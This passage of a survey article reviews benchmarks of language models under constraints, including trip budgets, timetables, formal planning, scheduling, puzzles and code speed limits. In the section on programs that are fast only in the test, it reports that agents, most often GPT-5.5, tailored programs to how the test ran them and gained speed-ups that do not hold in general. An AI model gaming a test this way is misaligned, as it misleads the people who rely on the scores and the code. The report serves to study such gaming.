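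A budget is also easier to meet if the model ignores these needs. In the trip from the last section, the hotel costs 90 dollars a night, and the night flight is a trap because it brings the total to 470 dollars on a budget of 450. Suppose this hotel has a lift and another without one costs 70 dollars a night. With the cheaper hotel, the night-flight trip costs 410 dollars, so the night flight is no longer a trap. This plan passes the budget check but fails the check on the traveller's needs. GPT-5.6 failed the needs check so often that this could explain some of its success with tight budgets. To measure the effect of a tight budget, we should therefore count only plans that meet every other requirement.

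### When time is the scarce resource

A day also has a fixed number of hours, and the best results on tightly scheduled trips are much worse than the best results on staying within budget. *WorldTravel* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 150 trips in Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona and Florence. Its main score is the share of plans with a workable timetable. Prices and the choice of hotel count only towards a separate score.

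Each activity has to start at an available time, fit within opening hours and last long enough. There also has to be enough time between activities:

start of the next activity ≥ end of the last one + travel time + time to arrive early.

In one example, a Berlin museum has tours at 14:00, 16:00 and 17:00. The museum closes at 18:00 and a thorough visit takes at least four hours, so only the 14:00 tour works. Lunch, the previous stop, is 15 minutes away, so visiting the museum means the traveller has to leave lunch by 13:45, or earlier to allow for queues.

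GPT-5.2 did best, producing a workable timetable for 32.7% of the trips. This fell to 19.3% when it had to read the details from pictures of web pages instead of text. Five people with graduate-level education managed 77.9% on a sample of 30 trips.

Two further experiments used the same trips but changed one condition each. The first gave the models all the opening hours, travel times and available slots at the start, for the 30 trips with the most fixed bookings. GPT-5.2 solved 11 of the 30 with or without this help, so its failures on these trips don't seem to come from poor searching. The second told the models to ignore prices and hotel choice. GPT-5.2's score across all 150 trips rose only from 32.7% to 33.3%, so its timetable failures didn't come from having to work out costs.

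The models' average score fell from 36.3% on trips with six or seven timetable constraints to 18.3% with eight or nine and 3.4% with ten or eleven. *WorldTravel* describes this as a capacity limit at about ten constraints. GPT-5.2 did better than the other models, scoring more than 40% on trips with up to nine constraints, but its score also dropped at ten or eleven, to 13.5%.

All-or-nothing scoring explains only part of this drop. If constraints were independent and equally hard in every group, the 36.3% score on the smallest trips would mean that models satisfied each constraint about 86% of the time. They would then score about 27% and 19% on the next two groups, but they actually scored 18.3% and 3.4%. So unlike the gap in DeepPlanning, this decline suggests that something gets harder as constraints accumulate.

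The constraints may interact, as they do around the Berlin museum. But the groups contain different trips, and the ones with more constraints may be harder in other ways. This explanation also doesn't easily fit the 30 trips with the most fixed bookings, because GPT-5.2 did slightly better on them (36.7%) than on the whole set. A fixed booking rules out many timetables, but it also settles part of the plan.

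Timed entry and opening hours were the hardest kind of constraint. On average, models working from text satisfied them 27% of the time, compared with 40% for the gaps between activities and 42% for the length of visits. The researchers suggest that a booked slot is difficult because it has to fit everything that comes after it, which makes it partly a global problem. But in their own example of a failure, the model scheduled the museum visit for the morning, when there was no tour, a mistake it could have found by checking the museum alone.

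### Which requirement gives way

When a trip can't easily satisfy everything, some models keep to the budget and give up something else. *TravelEval* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,150 requests to test agents built on seven language models, and gave a tight budget to 30% of the hardest independent requests. Keeping within budget was one of the agents' main weaknesses overall. But as a traveller's preferences accumulated, the agents tended to prioritise numerical limits such as the budget and neglect the preferences.

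A budget is a single number, so it may be easier to track than a list of preferences. But preferences can also make a fixed budget tighter by raising the cost of the cheapest valid trip. Suppose a traveller has 1,000 dollars and the cheapest valid trip costs 700, so the ratio of budget to cost is 1.43. If the traveller then asks for a particular type of hotel and a direct train, and the cheapest valid trip now costs 950, the ratio falls to 1.05. A test that adds preferences may therefore also measure the effect of a tighter budget.

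Making a plan cheaper can also cause it to break other requirements. In *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner*, Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o (May 2024 version) a second step that replaced expensive parts of a TravelPlanner itinerary with cheaper ones. The share of plans that passed every check rose from 25% to 35%, but the share of individual commonsense checks passed fell from 88.9% to 81.1%. When the second step also corrected other problems, the plans passed 91.9% of the commonsense checks, and 45% of the plans passed every check. The size of these gains is uncertain, because the share of plans that passed every check without any repair varies from 10% to 25% between the paper's experiments.

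## Do models still plan when formal problems gain constraints or lose familiar names?

Besides planning, a trip-planning task requires searching, copying prices and guessing what an older traveller needs, so it's hard to tell why a plan failed. Formal planning problems remove those extra tasks by stating every fact and rule exactly, and a program can check any answer. Researchers can therefore change only the names in a problem, or add a single constraint, and measure how the score changes.

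### A problem with three blocks

A formal planning problem has a start state, a goal and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the action, and effects, which are the facts it changes. Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which a red block sits on a blue block, with a yellow block beside them. The goal is to reverse the red and blue blocks using a robot hand that holds one block at a time. The shortest plan takes four actions.

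| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack red from blue | Hand empty, red on blue, nothing on red | Hand holds red, nothing on blue |
| Put down red | Hand holds red | Red on the table, hand empty |
| Pick up blue | Hand empty, blue on the table, nothing on blue | Hand holds blue |
| Stack blue on red | Hand holds blue, nothing on red | Blue on red, hand empty |

The standard checking program, VAL, goes through a plan one action at a time, checking that each action's preconditions hold and then applying its effects. After the last action, it compares the final state with the goal. If the plan started by picking up the blue block, VAL would reject it because the red block is still on top.

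### What happens when the names change

Early language models could hardly solve such problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that more recent models compete with the best planning programs. They first published the study in November 2025 and have since added newer models.

The test has 360 tasks of eight kinds, including stacking blocks, running a lift and delivering packages. The eight kinds come from a 2023 competition for planning programs, but the researchers generated new tasks so the models couldn't have seen the answers. The largest block problem has 477 blocks, while an earlier, widely used test had at most five. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. The planning programs had 30 minutes per task.

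The researchers then replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which makes no difference to the planning programs.

| System | Solved with familiar names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 | 0% |
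| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 20 | 0 | −100% |

Scorpion Maidu won the competition's track for finding any valid plan, and LAMA is an older program that researchers often use for comparison.

GPT-5 solved 53 fewer tasks when random names replaced the familiar ones, and it did worse on all eight kinds of task. The structure of the tasks hadn't changed, so the familiar names must have been helping it. That is consistent with pattern matching, but familiar names may also just make a long problem easier to keep track of. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer. Some of that drop may be chance, since its score on package deliveries rose from 30 to 34.

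Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks with random names, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on familiar wording. Recognising a familiar structure doesn't seem to explain its success either. If it did, the model's score should have held up better on the four of the eight kinds of task that its written working shows it often identified, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Instead, its score fell by seven tasks on both groups, from 104 to 97 on the kinds it recognised and from 141 to 134 on the others. It also wrote much more working when the names were random, as we would expect if it had to build up its own picture of each problem.

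However, solving these tasks doesn't always take much foresight, because any valid plan counts. Corrêa and colleagues note that models do especially well on tasks with repetitive actions. In the block problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from scratch. This always works, but it can waste many moves. Suppose the goal in the three-block example is yellow on red on blue. The shortest plan takes two actions, picking up yellow and stacking it on red. Taking the existing tower apart first brings the total to six. A limit of five actions would rule out the longer plan, but the test has no such limit. Corrêa and colleagues write that planning programs still have "a decisive advantage" when the task is to find a shortest plan.

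### What one extra sentence does

Huang and colleagues wrote 100 constraints for block problems and paired each with one problem. In the three-block example, one constraint requires moving the yellow block immediately after the red block. This increases the shortest plan from four actions to six.

A single sentence like this cut the share of correct plans for three models from 2025: from 98% to 59% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 91% to 54% for DeepSeek R1, and from 61% to 28% for the smaller Qwen3-32B. Scores fell by similar amounts in another task, finding a coin in a house with up to 11 rooms.

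The researchers also combined added constraints with arbitrary names. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Flash.

| Names | No added constraint | One added constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 98% | 59% |
| Arbitrary | 88% | 25% |

If the two changes lowered the score independently, we would expect a score of about 53% with both (0.88 × 59 ÷ 98). The actual score was 25%. So a model can do well on renamed problems and still rely on familiar names when it has to handle something new.

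Another of their experiments weakens this evidence of shallow planning, because it suggests that much of the trouble lies in understanding the added sentence. In this experiment, the model only translated the problem into PDDL, and a planning program found the plan. With the constraint added, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 97% to 60%, almost exactly as much as when it did the planning itself. Its score was 74% when it translated the original problem first and then edited the translation to include the constraint. A program did all the searching in both cases, so these losses can't come from the model's own planning.

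The constraints also differ in how they affect difficulty. Some change the start or the goal, which can make a problem easier. For example, asking for all three blocks on the table reduces the shortest plan to two actions. Others make the problem impossible, such as a rule that no stack may be more than one block high. If the score counts only plans that VAL accepts, as its definition suggests, a model that correctly said "no plan exists" would get no credit. This scoring can't explain the whole drop, though, because a version of the translation method that also let the model correct its errors reached 76% on the same block problems.

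### When constraints pile up

*LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems by generating constraints automatically. Its program finds a shortest plan for a problem, then looks for constraints that rule out that plan but leave the problem solvable. In one example, an agent has to reach a red ball in another room, which takes four actions. The added constraints require that a green door stay locked, that the agent visit a certain room, and that a purple box later be in another room. With these constraints, the shortest plan takes 14 actions.

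The models had to find a shortest plan, so the test is as strict as a budget ratio of exactly 1, but it limits actions instead of money. The table shows how often OpenAI's o3 (2025) solved block problems. The bottom row gives the success rates predicted if each constraint independently has a 76% chance of causing no failure.

| Number of constraints | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
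| Shortest plan found | 76% | 30% | 26% | 10% | 0% |
| Prediction | 76% | 44% | 25% | 15% | 6% |

There were only 30 problems for each number of constraints, so differences of around ten percentage points could easily be chance. The prediction fits fairly well. Unlike the results for timetables in *WorldTravel*, these scores don't suggest that constraints become much harder to satisfy when combined. The scores may fall mainly because each constraint is another chance to make a mistake.

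With ten constraints, most of the models usually failed to produce any valid plan, let alone a shortest one. Their errors included picking up a box without facing it and treating a space as empty when it held a door. DeepSeek R1's written reasoning included looking ahead and backing out of bad choices. But it tended to find one valid plan and then try to shorten it, which doesn't always lead to a shortest plan.

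Adding constraints also made the plans longer, and length alone can cause failures. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Sokoban puzzles in a straight corridor, where the player only has to push one box to the far end. The puzzles require almost no decisions, but GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-oss 120B did increasingly badly when the solution took more than about 25 moves, though the test also capped the length of their output. The researchers suggest that small counting errors add up over many steps. Small arithmetic errors can add up in the same way when a tight budget requires many sums.

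However, these models can sometimes produce long plans. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 actions for one of Corrêa and colleagues' lift problems. A lift plan may be easier to keep track of than a corridor plan because each step names a particular passenger or floor, whereas a corridor plan repeats the same move and the model has to count exactly.

### Do resource limits hurt more than other constraints?

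The constraints in *LEXICON* concern the state of the world and the order of events, not money or equipment. Scheduling problems include limited resources directly. Jain and Wetter (2025), in *R-ConstraintBench*, gave nine models lists of tasks with fixed durations and asked for a start time for each. At every moment, the schedule has to satisfy

total demand of the tasks under way ≤ capacity available.

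If a company has one forklift, two tasks that need it can't overlap, and neither can run while the forklift is out for inspection. Every problem in the test has a solution.

The researchers started with problems that had only ordering rules, such as "finish task 2 before task 6". They then added periods when a resource was unavailable, earliest start times and deadlines, and pairs of tasks that couldn't overlap. In another version, they presented the same kind of problem as a story about moving servers between data centres. The table shows the scores of the four best models, all from 2025. A score of 1 means that every schedule was valid, and problems with more ordering rules count for more.

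| Model | Ordering rules only | Mixed constraints | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| o3 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| Grok 4 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

When different kinds of constraint interacted, performance collapsed for Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but hardly changed for GPT-5 and o3, so Jain and Wetter's conclusion that such interactions cause collapse is too general. GPT-5 and o3 did much worse on the data-centre problems, even though those tasks have meaningful names, so familiar wording doesn't always help. Those problems also have different durations, resources and numbers of tasks, so the wording may not have caused the drop.

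Ordering mistakes made up 68.4% of GPT-5's errors and 93.7% of o3's. Using too much of a resource, or using it when it was unavailable, made up between 0.6% and 11.2% of each model's errors, so resource limits don't appear to be the main cause of failure. Similarly, in the travel results, GPT-5.6 usually stayed within budget but failed other requirements.

These percentages probably understate the effect of resource limits. A problem can have up to 200 ordering rules but only a few resources, so there are many more chances to get the order wrong. Some resource errors may also be counted in another category. In a sample data-centre problem, the rules against overlapping tasks amount to a limit of one forklift. Overlaps made up nearly half of the errors by Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

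It's also unclear how often the resource limits were binding. In a sample problem with 12 tasks, separate rules already stop more than 40 of the 66 possible pairs from overlapping, so the resource limits have little left to rule out. To find out whether resource limits are especially hard for models, we would need to give them the same scheduling problem with one forklift and with two, and remove the rules that duplicate the limit.

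### Tighter is not always harder

*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* shows how a problem can get harder and then easier as it gains constraints. In one version of its logic puzzles, a group must agree on what to order. Each person has three wishes, such as "nachos", "ratatouille" and "no pie", and at least one of them must be met.

With *n* dishes there are 2ⁿ possible orders. Three wishes about different dishes rule out one order in eight, so *m* people with random wishes leave an average of

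2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ

orders that satisfy everyone. The table shows the result for ten dishes, which allow 1,024 orders.

| People | People per dish | Average number of orders that work |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 71 |
| 43 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| 80 | 8.0 | 0.02 |

With few people per dish, many orders work and it's easy to find one. With very many, almost every puzzle is impossible, and a search program soon runs into contradictions. The hardest puzzles are in between, near 4.27 people per dish. A large random puzzle there is about as likely to have a solution as not, so a search program often has to try many possibilities before it finds a solution or rules one out.

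Most of the models, including GPT-4o (2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025), did well on puzzles with few or many constraints, but their accuracy fell to about 10% on those in between. DeepSeek R1 did better on these middle puzzles than the others did on puzzles with few constraints. Success on the most constrained puzzles is weak evidence of reasoning, though, because most of them have no solution, so a model that usually answers "impossible" will usually be right.

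The same probably applies to budgets. The hardest are likely to have ratios just above and just below 1, such as $435 and $425 for a $430 trip.

### Letting another program do the search

A model that struggles to search for a plan can translate the problem into a formal language and pass it to a solver, a program that does the searching. In principle this should be much easier. Ten meetings with 20 possible times each can be arranged in about 10 trillion ways, but the model only has to state each rule once.

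In practice, translating problems into a formal language often works worse than solving them directly. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches using six models on calendars, trips, meetings and logic puzzles. Translating did worse in 15 of the 24 comparisons. Leaving out the easy calendar tasks, its score on the problems with the most constraints was less than half its score on those with the fewest in 10 of 12 comparisons.

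Most of the translation errors that Amonkar and colleagues examined were misstated constraints, such as a start time entered as an end time. The solver then correctly solves the wrong problem. If a model writes a budget of 540 dollars instead of 450, the solver guarantees only that the trip costs no more than 540. A solver doesn't help much in the Sokoban corridors either, probably because the model still has to count the squares correctly when it describes the corridor.

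Translation is most useful when the names are unfamiliar. On Huang and colleagues' renamed block problems without added constraints, DeepSeek V3.2 with thinking solved 33% directly and 100% by translating. Qwen2.5-32B, a small model from 2024, solved 1% directly and 89% by translating. A model that can hardly plan can therefore score high if a solver does the planning.

A model and a solver together do plan, since the solver works out which actions lead to the goal. But the model itself contributes only knowledge of the actions and limits, which is one of the two parts of planning that Kambhampati describes. If the model writes its own search program instead, it has at least worked out how to find a plan. Amonkar and colleagues also found cases where DeepSeek R1 did the planning itself, solving the problem in its working and then writing a program that simply printed the answer. A test of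 the model's own planning should therefore forbid solvers, as Corrêa and colleagues did, or examine the programs that the model writes.

### Puzzles with a checker

A checker helps less than a solver because it finds mistakes without suggesting a better move. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested 51 models on logic puzzles such as sudoku, each with exactly one solution. In one setting, the model had to give the whole solution at once. In another, it could make moves, use a program to see which rules those moves broke, and try again.

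Models were improving quickly. Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, solved 3.3% of 300 puzzles in one go at its high reasoning setting, while its 2026 successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 20.0%. Written reasoning also made a large difference, with GPT-5.2 solving 0.3% of the puzzles without it and 27.0% at the highest setting. Familiarity seems to matter less than we might expect, since the best score was 100% on norinori, a fairly obscure shading puzzle, but only 33.3% on sudoku. However, the sudoku grids may have been harder.

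With the checker, GPT-5.2 solved 56.0% of a smaller set of 84 puzzles, compared with 20.2% of the same puzzles in one go. Revising a bad choice is part of planning, but here the checker detected the bad choices. The models could also request unlimited checks. Half of all attempts took 29 turns or more, and the longest took 1,221. A cap on the number of checks would show how much of the gain depends on trial and error, because the model would have to find more of its mistakes before making a move.

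## Can models write programs that meet a time or memory limit?

Unlike the fixed price of a trip, the time and memory a program needs depend on how much data it gets. A program can therefore pass every small test and still be far too slow in real use. Models from 2025 and 2026 often write programs that work but are slower than they need to be. Some well-known scores make the problem look worse than it is, though, because they come from a test that also fails programs for being too fast.

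### One problem, three programs

Suppose a program has to check whether any number appears twice in a list. One method compares every pair of numbers, which takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons for a list of *n* numbers with no repeats. Another goes through the list once and keeps a set of the numbers it has seen. A third sorts the list in place, which puts equal numbers side by side, and then compares neighbours. The times in the table assume a computer that does ten million steps a second.

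| Method | Steps for 1,000 numbers | Steps for 1 million numbers | Time for 1 million | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare all pairs | 499,500 | About 500 billion | About 14 hours | Almost none |
| Keep a set | 1,000 | 1 million | 0.1 seconds | Up to 1 million numbers |
| Sort, then compare neighbours | About 11,000 | About 21 million | About 2 seconds | Almost none |

Programmers describe this growth with a complexity class. Comparing all pairs takes O(*n*²) time, so doubling the list roughly quadruples the time. Keeping a set takes O(*n*) time, so doubling the list doubles the time, but the memory the set uses also doubles. Sorting takes O(*n* log *n*) time, which grows only a little faster than O(*n*).

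With a limit of ten seconds, all three programs pass on 10,000 numbers, but the one that compares all pairs fails on a million. If memory also can't hold a second copy of the list, only the one that sorts passes.

Programming contests use time limits to rule out inefficient programs. *BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a contest problem with up to 300,000 items and a one-second limit. An O(*n*²) program would need roughly 100 billion operations, so the limit effectively requires an O(*n* log *n*) solution.

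A slow program can easily look like a fast one. In Python, the code that checks whether a number has already been seen is the same whether the program stores earlier numbers in a list or a set. With a list, Python searches from the beginning each time, so the total work is O(*n*²). The program may therefore exceed the time limit because it created a list on a different line from the slow check.

### Asking for a particular speed

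BigO(Bench), from researchers at Meta, covers 3,105 contest problems with 1,190,250 human solutions. A program estimates each solution's complexity class by running it on larger and larger inputs, up to 3,000 times the original size, and recording the running time and peak memory. It repeats each measurement ten times and picks the class whose growth curve fits best, with a preference for simpler classes.

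The benchmark has three tasks:

- state the complexity class of an existing program
- write a working program in a requested class
- write the fastest possible program within that class, which the benchmark then ranks against human solutions.

For the second task, Chambon and colleagues report that DeepSeek R1 solved more than 70% of the contest problems but scored only 4.8% when told which time complexity to meet. The models they tested were actually smaller ones trained on R1's output. The best scores were 6.5% for time, by Qwen3 32B, and 5.6% for memory, by Llama 3.1 Nemotron-Ultra. All of these models date from 2025.

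The two numbers measure different things. The 4.8% is an All@1 score, which requires a correct program for every complexity class the benchmark lists for a problem. The time test has 311 problems and 640 combinations of problem and class, an average of about two classes per problem. To get credit for the repeated-number problem, a model might have to write the set program when asked for O(*n*) and the all-pairs program when asked for O(*n*²). If it wrote the set program both times, it would score zero on that problem.

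The table separates these requests. "R1-Llama 70B" is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output.

| Model | Working program, no class requested | Fastest class | Slower classes | Average over classes | Every class (All@1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Ultra 253B | 80.0% | 51.8% | 15.6% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| R1-Llama 70B | 70.1% | 46.5% | 12.1% | 29.2% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.0% | 43.5% | 15.1% | 29.1% | 6.5% |
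| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.4% | 25.7% | 9.8% | 17.7% | 3.3% |

R1-Llama's All@1 score is low mostly because it combines an ordinary result with a very poor one. If success on the fastest class were independent of success on one slower class, the chance of both would be 0.465 × 0.121, or about 5.6%.

The slower classes don't test a hard limit, because a program that is faster than necessary still meets a time limit. When models failed on a slower class, 61% to 94% of their programs, depending on the model, were in a faster class than requested, and at most 12% were in a slower one.

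Requiring the fastest class is much closer to setting a real time limit, and R1-Llama's score fell from 70.1% to 46.5% under this requirement. In about 23% of its attempts, it wrote a working program in the wrong class. That is about a third of its working programs, and the shares for Nemotron-Ultra and Qwen3 were similar.

Measurement errors may explain part of this. In a sample of solutions, the automatic labels agreed with human ones on 84% for time and 82% for memory. If the time labels are wrong equally often for R1-Llama's programs, they would misclassify about 11 of the 70 working programs in every 100 attempts, or nearly half of the apparent misses. Chambon and colleagues show that such errors lower every score by about the same proportion, which makes the scores less accurate but hardly affects the ranking of models.

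The benchmark also includes a paired test of whether a model uses the request at all. Stating the target made almost no difference for Llama 3.1 70B (2024), an older model, which produced a working program in the fastest class 19.0% of the time when the prompt named no class and 20.3% of the time when it asked for that class.

### Did training reward only fast programs?

Chambon and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may do poorly on tasks that their training never rewarded. A contest checker rewards a program for being correct and fast enough, not for being deliberately slow.

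Two rows of the table support this. DeepSeek made R1-Llama 70B by training Llama 3.3 70B on R1's reasoning. The training raised the model's score by 21 percentage points on the fastest class, the kind of program that contests reward, but by only two points on the slower ones.

A slower program isn't hard to write, either. A model could turn an O(*n*) program into an O(*n* log *n*) one by adding a pointless sort. The models could also name a problem's slower classes when asked, which suggests that they write the fastest solution out of habit, not because they don't know the alternatives. Such a model resembles the solver that always takes the cheapest flight. It will meet many time limits, but it may choose its method without considering the limit.

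However, nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the training rewarded, and Chambon and colleagues didn't test their suggestion by rewarding a model for hitting the requested class. When they trained Llama 3.1 70B on human examples from each class, its All@1 score for time fell from 3.1% to 1.2%. Some failures may also come from how models interpret an unusual request, since changing the notation raised QwQ 32B's score from 8.3% to 11.7%.

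### The same problem with more data

A better test of a hard limit keeps the problem the same and increases the amount of data. In *AlgoBench*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) modified contest problems with known solutions so that the original method fails. Some changes only raise the maximum input size. Others alter the goal or let the data change while the program runs.

The researchers ran the original solution on each changed problem to check that it failed. They discarded the 347 of 1,212 candidates that it still passed. Without that check, the original solution would have met the limit in more than a quarter of the "harder" problems.

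In one experiment, the researchers raised the input size in steps from 2,000 to 200,000. Scores fell most between 10,000 and 50,000, where many O(*n*²) programs start to run out of time. A program that checks every pair of items has about 50 million pairs to check at 10,000 items and 1.25 billion at 50,000. The position of the drop suggests that models often kept using a slow method when the input was too large for it.

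Newer models also had trouble with the changed problems. GPT-5.4 (2026) solved 92.3% of the originals and 55.8% of the changed versions, and Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) solved 86.5% and 56.5%. Written reasoning helped a lot, as it did with DeepPlanning's trips. When the prompt told the models to reason before writing code, GPT-5.4 solved 69.9% of the changed versions and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.1%.

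Showing GPT-5.4 the most similar original problem also raised its score, to 70.7%. But the share of its wrong programs that reused the old method rose from 19.2% to 27.5%. The familiar example seems to have helped the model in some cases and misled it in others, as we would expect if it relies partly on pattern matching.

These figures are rough because the two newer models attempted only 52 changed problems each and some of the reported results disagree. GPT-4o scores 50.0% on changed problems in one table and 72.7% in another, which apparently covers a much smaller set. The claim that failures come mainly from reusing old methods is better supported for GPT-4o than for GPT-5.4, because about four-fifths of GPT-5.4's wrong programs did not reuse the old method.

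### Making existing software faster

In a large piece of software, the slow part may be hard to find, and a faster version must not break anything else. Tests of this skill usually compare the model with a human expert. *PerfAgent* (2026) explains how two of them, GSO and SWE-fficiency, do so:

speed-up ratio = agent's speed-up ÷ expert's speed-up

Suppose a task originally takes 60 seconds and an expert reduces it to 4, a speed-up of 15. An agent that achieves 0.23 of that speed-up would make the task about 3.5 times faster, so it would finish in about 17 seconds. This would meet a 20-second limit but not a 5-second one.

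That ratio is close to the results from 2025. According to *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), agents achieved less than 0.23 times the expert's speed-up on one set of 498 tasks and solved under 5% of another set of 102. In a third study, an agent fixed 3% of 81 performance bugs, and 20% when the researchers had it measure the speed of its own fix. So some failures came from the agent not checking how fast its fix was.

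Later tests still show a gap between working code and fast code. In *SWE-Opt* (2026), agents produced changes that passed the correctness tests up to 94.1% of the time, compared with at most 79.4% for models that answered in a single response, but without a corresponding gain in speed. *FormulaCode* (2026), whose models included Claude 4.0 Sonnet (2025), found that the gap depends on the optimization method. Agents beat the experts on tasks where the expert had run work in parallel or in batches, but did worse where the expert had moved work into lower-level code.

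The newest models in these tests achieved large speed-ups. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 12 correct but deliberately slow programs to speed up. It reports speed-ups rather than passes, so the table counts how many of the 12 tasks each agent would pass if the limit required a given speed-up. OpenCode, Codex and Claude Code are the software that connects the model to its tools.

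| Agent | At least 2 times as fast | At least 10 times | At least 15 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in OpenCode | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| Opus 4.7 in OpenCode | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 9 | 7 | 2 |

With a limit of ten times the original speed, GPT-5.5 looks clearly better than Opus 4.7, but at 15 times the difference disappears. The same limit can also be easy to meet for one program and impossible for another. None of these four agents made the first program more than 1.28 times as fast, while all of them made the climate model at least 14 times as fast whenever their result was valid. A fair limit would therefore be based on the fastest known version of each program, as the budget ratio is based on the cheapest valid trip.

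Each result comes from a single run, and the software around the model can greatly affect it. On a text-processing task, Opus 4.7 achieved a 23.5x speed-up in OpenCode and 1.04x in Claude Code. If the task had required a speed-up between those two, the same model would have looked capable in OpenCode and incapable in Claude Code.

### Are resource limits special?

Rules that have nothing to do with time or memory can cause losses of a similar size. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, asked agents to build the server behind a blogging website. The required behaviour was always the same, with 19 operations such as posting an article or a comment. The researchers then added up to three rules about how to build it:

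- divide the code into four layers, each in its own directory
- store the data in a particular database
- access the database through a particular library, rather than by writing queries directly.

They combined these rules with eight web frameworks to make 80 tasks. A set of 291 checks tested the finished server's behaviour, and separate programs tested whether the code followed the rules. The table shows the average share of behaviour checks passed, counting any run that broke a rule as zero. All four models used the same simple agent software.

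| Model | No added rules | One rule | Two rules | Three rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 (2026) | 88.6% | 92.5% | 66.8% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next (2026) | 86.4% | 66.4% | 52.6% | 46.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 (2026) | 85.4% | 70.9% | 62.9% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 78.2% | 49.3% | 27.1% | 48.0% |

The eight combinations of model and agent software that passed more than half the checks without added rules lost an average of 30 percentage points. The decline wasn't always steady, and Dente and colleagues advise caution about its exact size. GPT-5.2 did much better with three rules than with two, possibly because the third rule clarified how to handle the data.

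The agents mostly followed the rules but failed because their servers behaved incorrectly. When the researchers ignored rule violations in the scoring, no score changed by more than 2.7 points. GPT-5.6 similarly kept its trips within budget but neglected the traveller's other needs.

To measure each rule separately, the researchers compared tasks that differed only in that rule. Requiring the layers lowered scores by 9.1 points. Requiring a database lowered them by 14.3 or 19.3 points, depending on the database. Requiring the database library lowered them by 1.5 points or less, which could be chance. One explanation is that a database adds work, because an agent could otherwise keep the data in memory, while the library only changes how the agent does work it already has to do. If so, much of the "decay" comes from having more parts to get right, not from having fewer acceptable answers.

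No published test applies a time limit and an architectural rule to the same program, so we can't compare the two directly. But the 30-point loss here is similar to R1-Llama's 24-point loss when it had to produce the fastest class of program. Song and colleagues also found that larger inputs were the easiest of four main types of change for GPT-4o, which solved 50.0% of those problems, compared with 42.4% when the goal changed and 31.3% when the data could change while the program ran. So there's little evidence that resource limits are unusually hard for models.

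### Programs that are fast only in the test

A time limit depends on a measurement that can be wrong, for example when other activity on the computer slows the program down. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) points out that a benchmark should first show a reliable difference between its own ordinary and fast solutions. If it can't, it may not detect a model's improvement either.

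A program can also pass the tests but fail on other inputs. If every list used to test the repeated-number program has a repeat among its first hundred numbers, the all-pairs program could finish quickly by stopping at the first match, even though it would take hours on a list without repeats. A program that checked only the first hundred numbers would be even faster, but would give wrong answers on other lists.

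Some models find such shortcuts themselves. Cui and colleagues investigated a few speed-ups that were far larger than the rest. In one case, the agent studied how the test ran the program, then changed the program to fit those conditions without altering the final test, which made it extremely fast in the test but not in general. In the runs they inspected, the researchers saw this most often with GPT-5.5, but an agent using Kimi-K2.6 independently found one of the same shortcuts. The researchers discarded these results and repeated the tasks with stricter rules.

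The line between a shortcut and good engineering isn't always clear. Programmers often study how people use a program and speed up the most common cases. If a company processes the same kind of file every day, a program that is fast only on those files may be what it needs. Cui and colleagues count a speed-up only if the same idea still works when the test data is replaced with equivalent data.

Shortcuts, like familiar problems, let a model pass without finding a faster method, which makes a pass much weaker evidence of planning. Working out how a test will run a program can take foresight, though, so a model that finds a shortcut may still be planning, but for a high score rather than a faster program.

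A program can also pass the tests by accident. One of Song and colleagues' problems was to choose the most valuable items that fit within a weight capacity. Every sampled program passed, but all of them chose items by value per unit of weight, which doesn't always give the best total. For example, suppose the capacity is 10 and there are three items, one of weight 6 worth 7 and two of weight 5 worth 5 each. The programs' rule takes the item worth 7 first, which leaves no room for the other two, worth 10 together.

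## What do very small instruction sets reveal?

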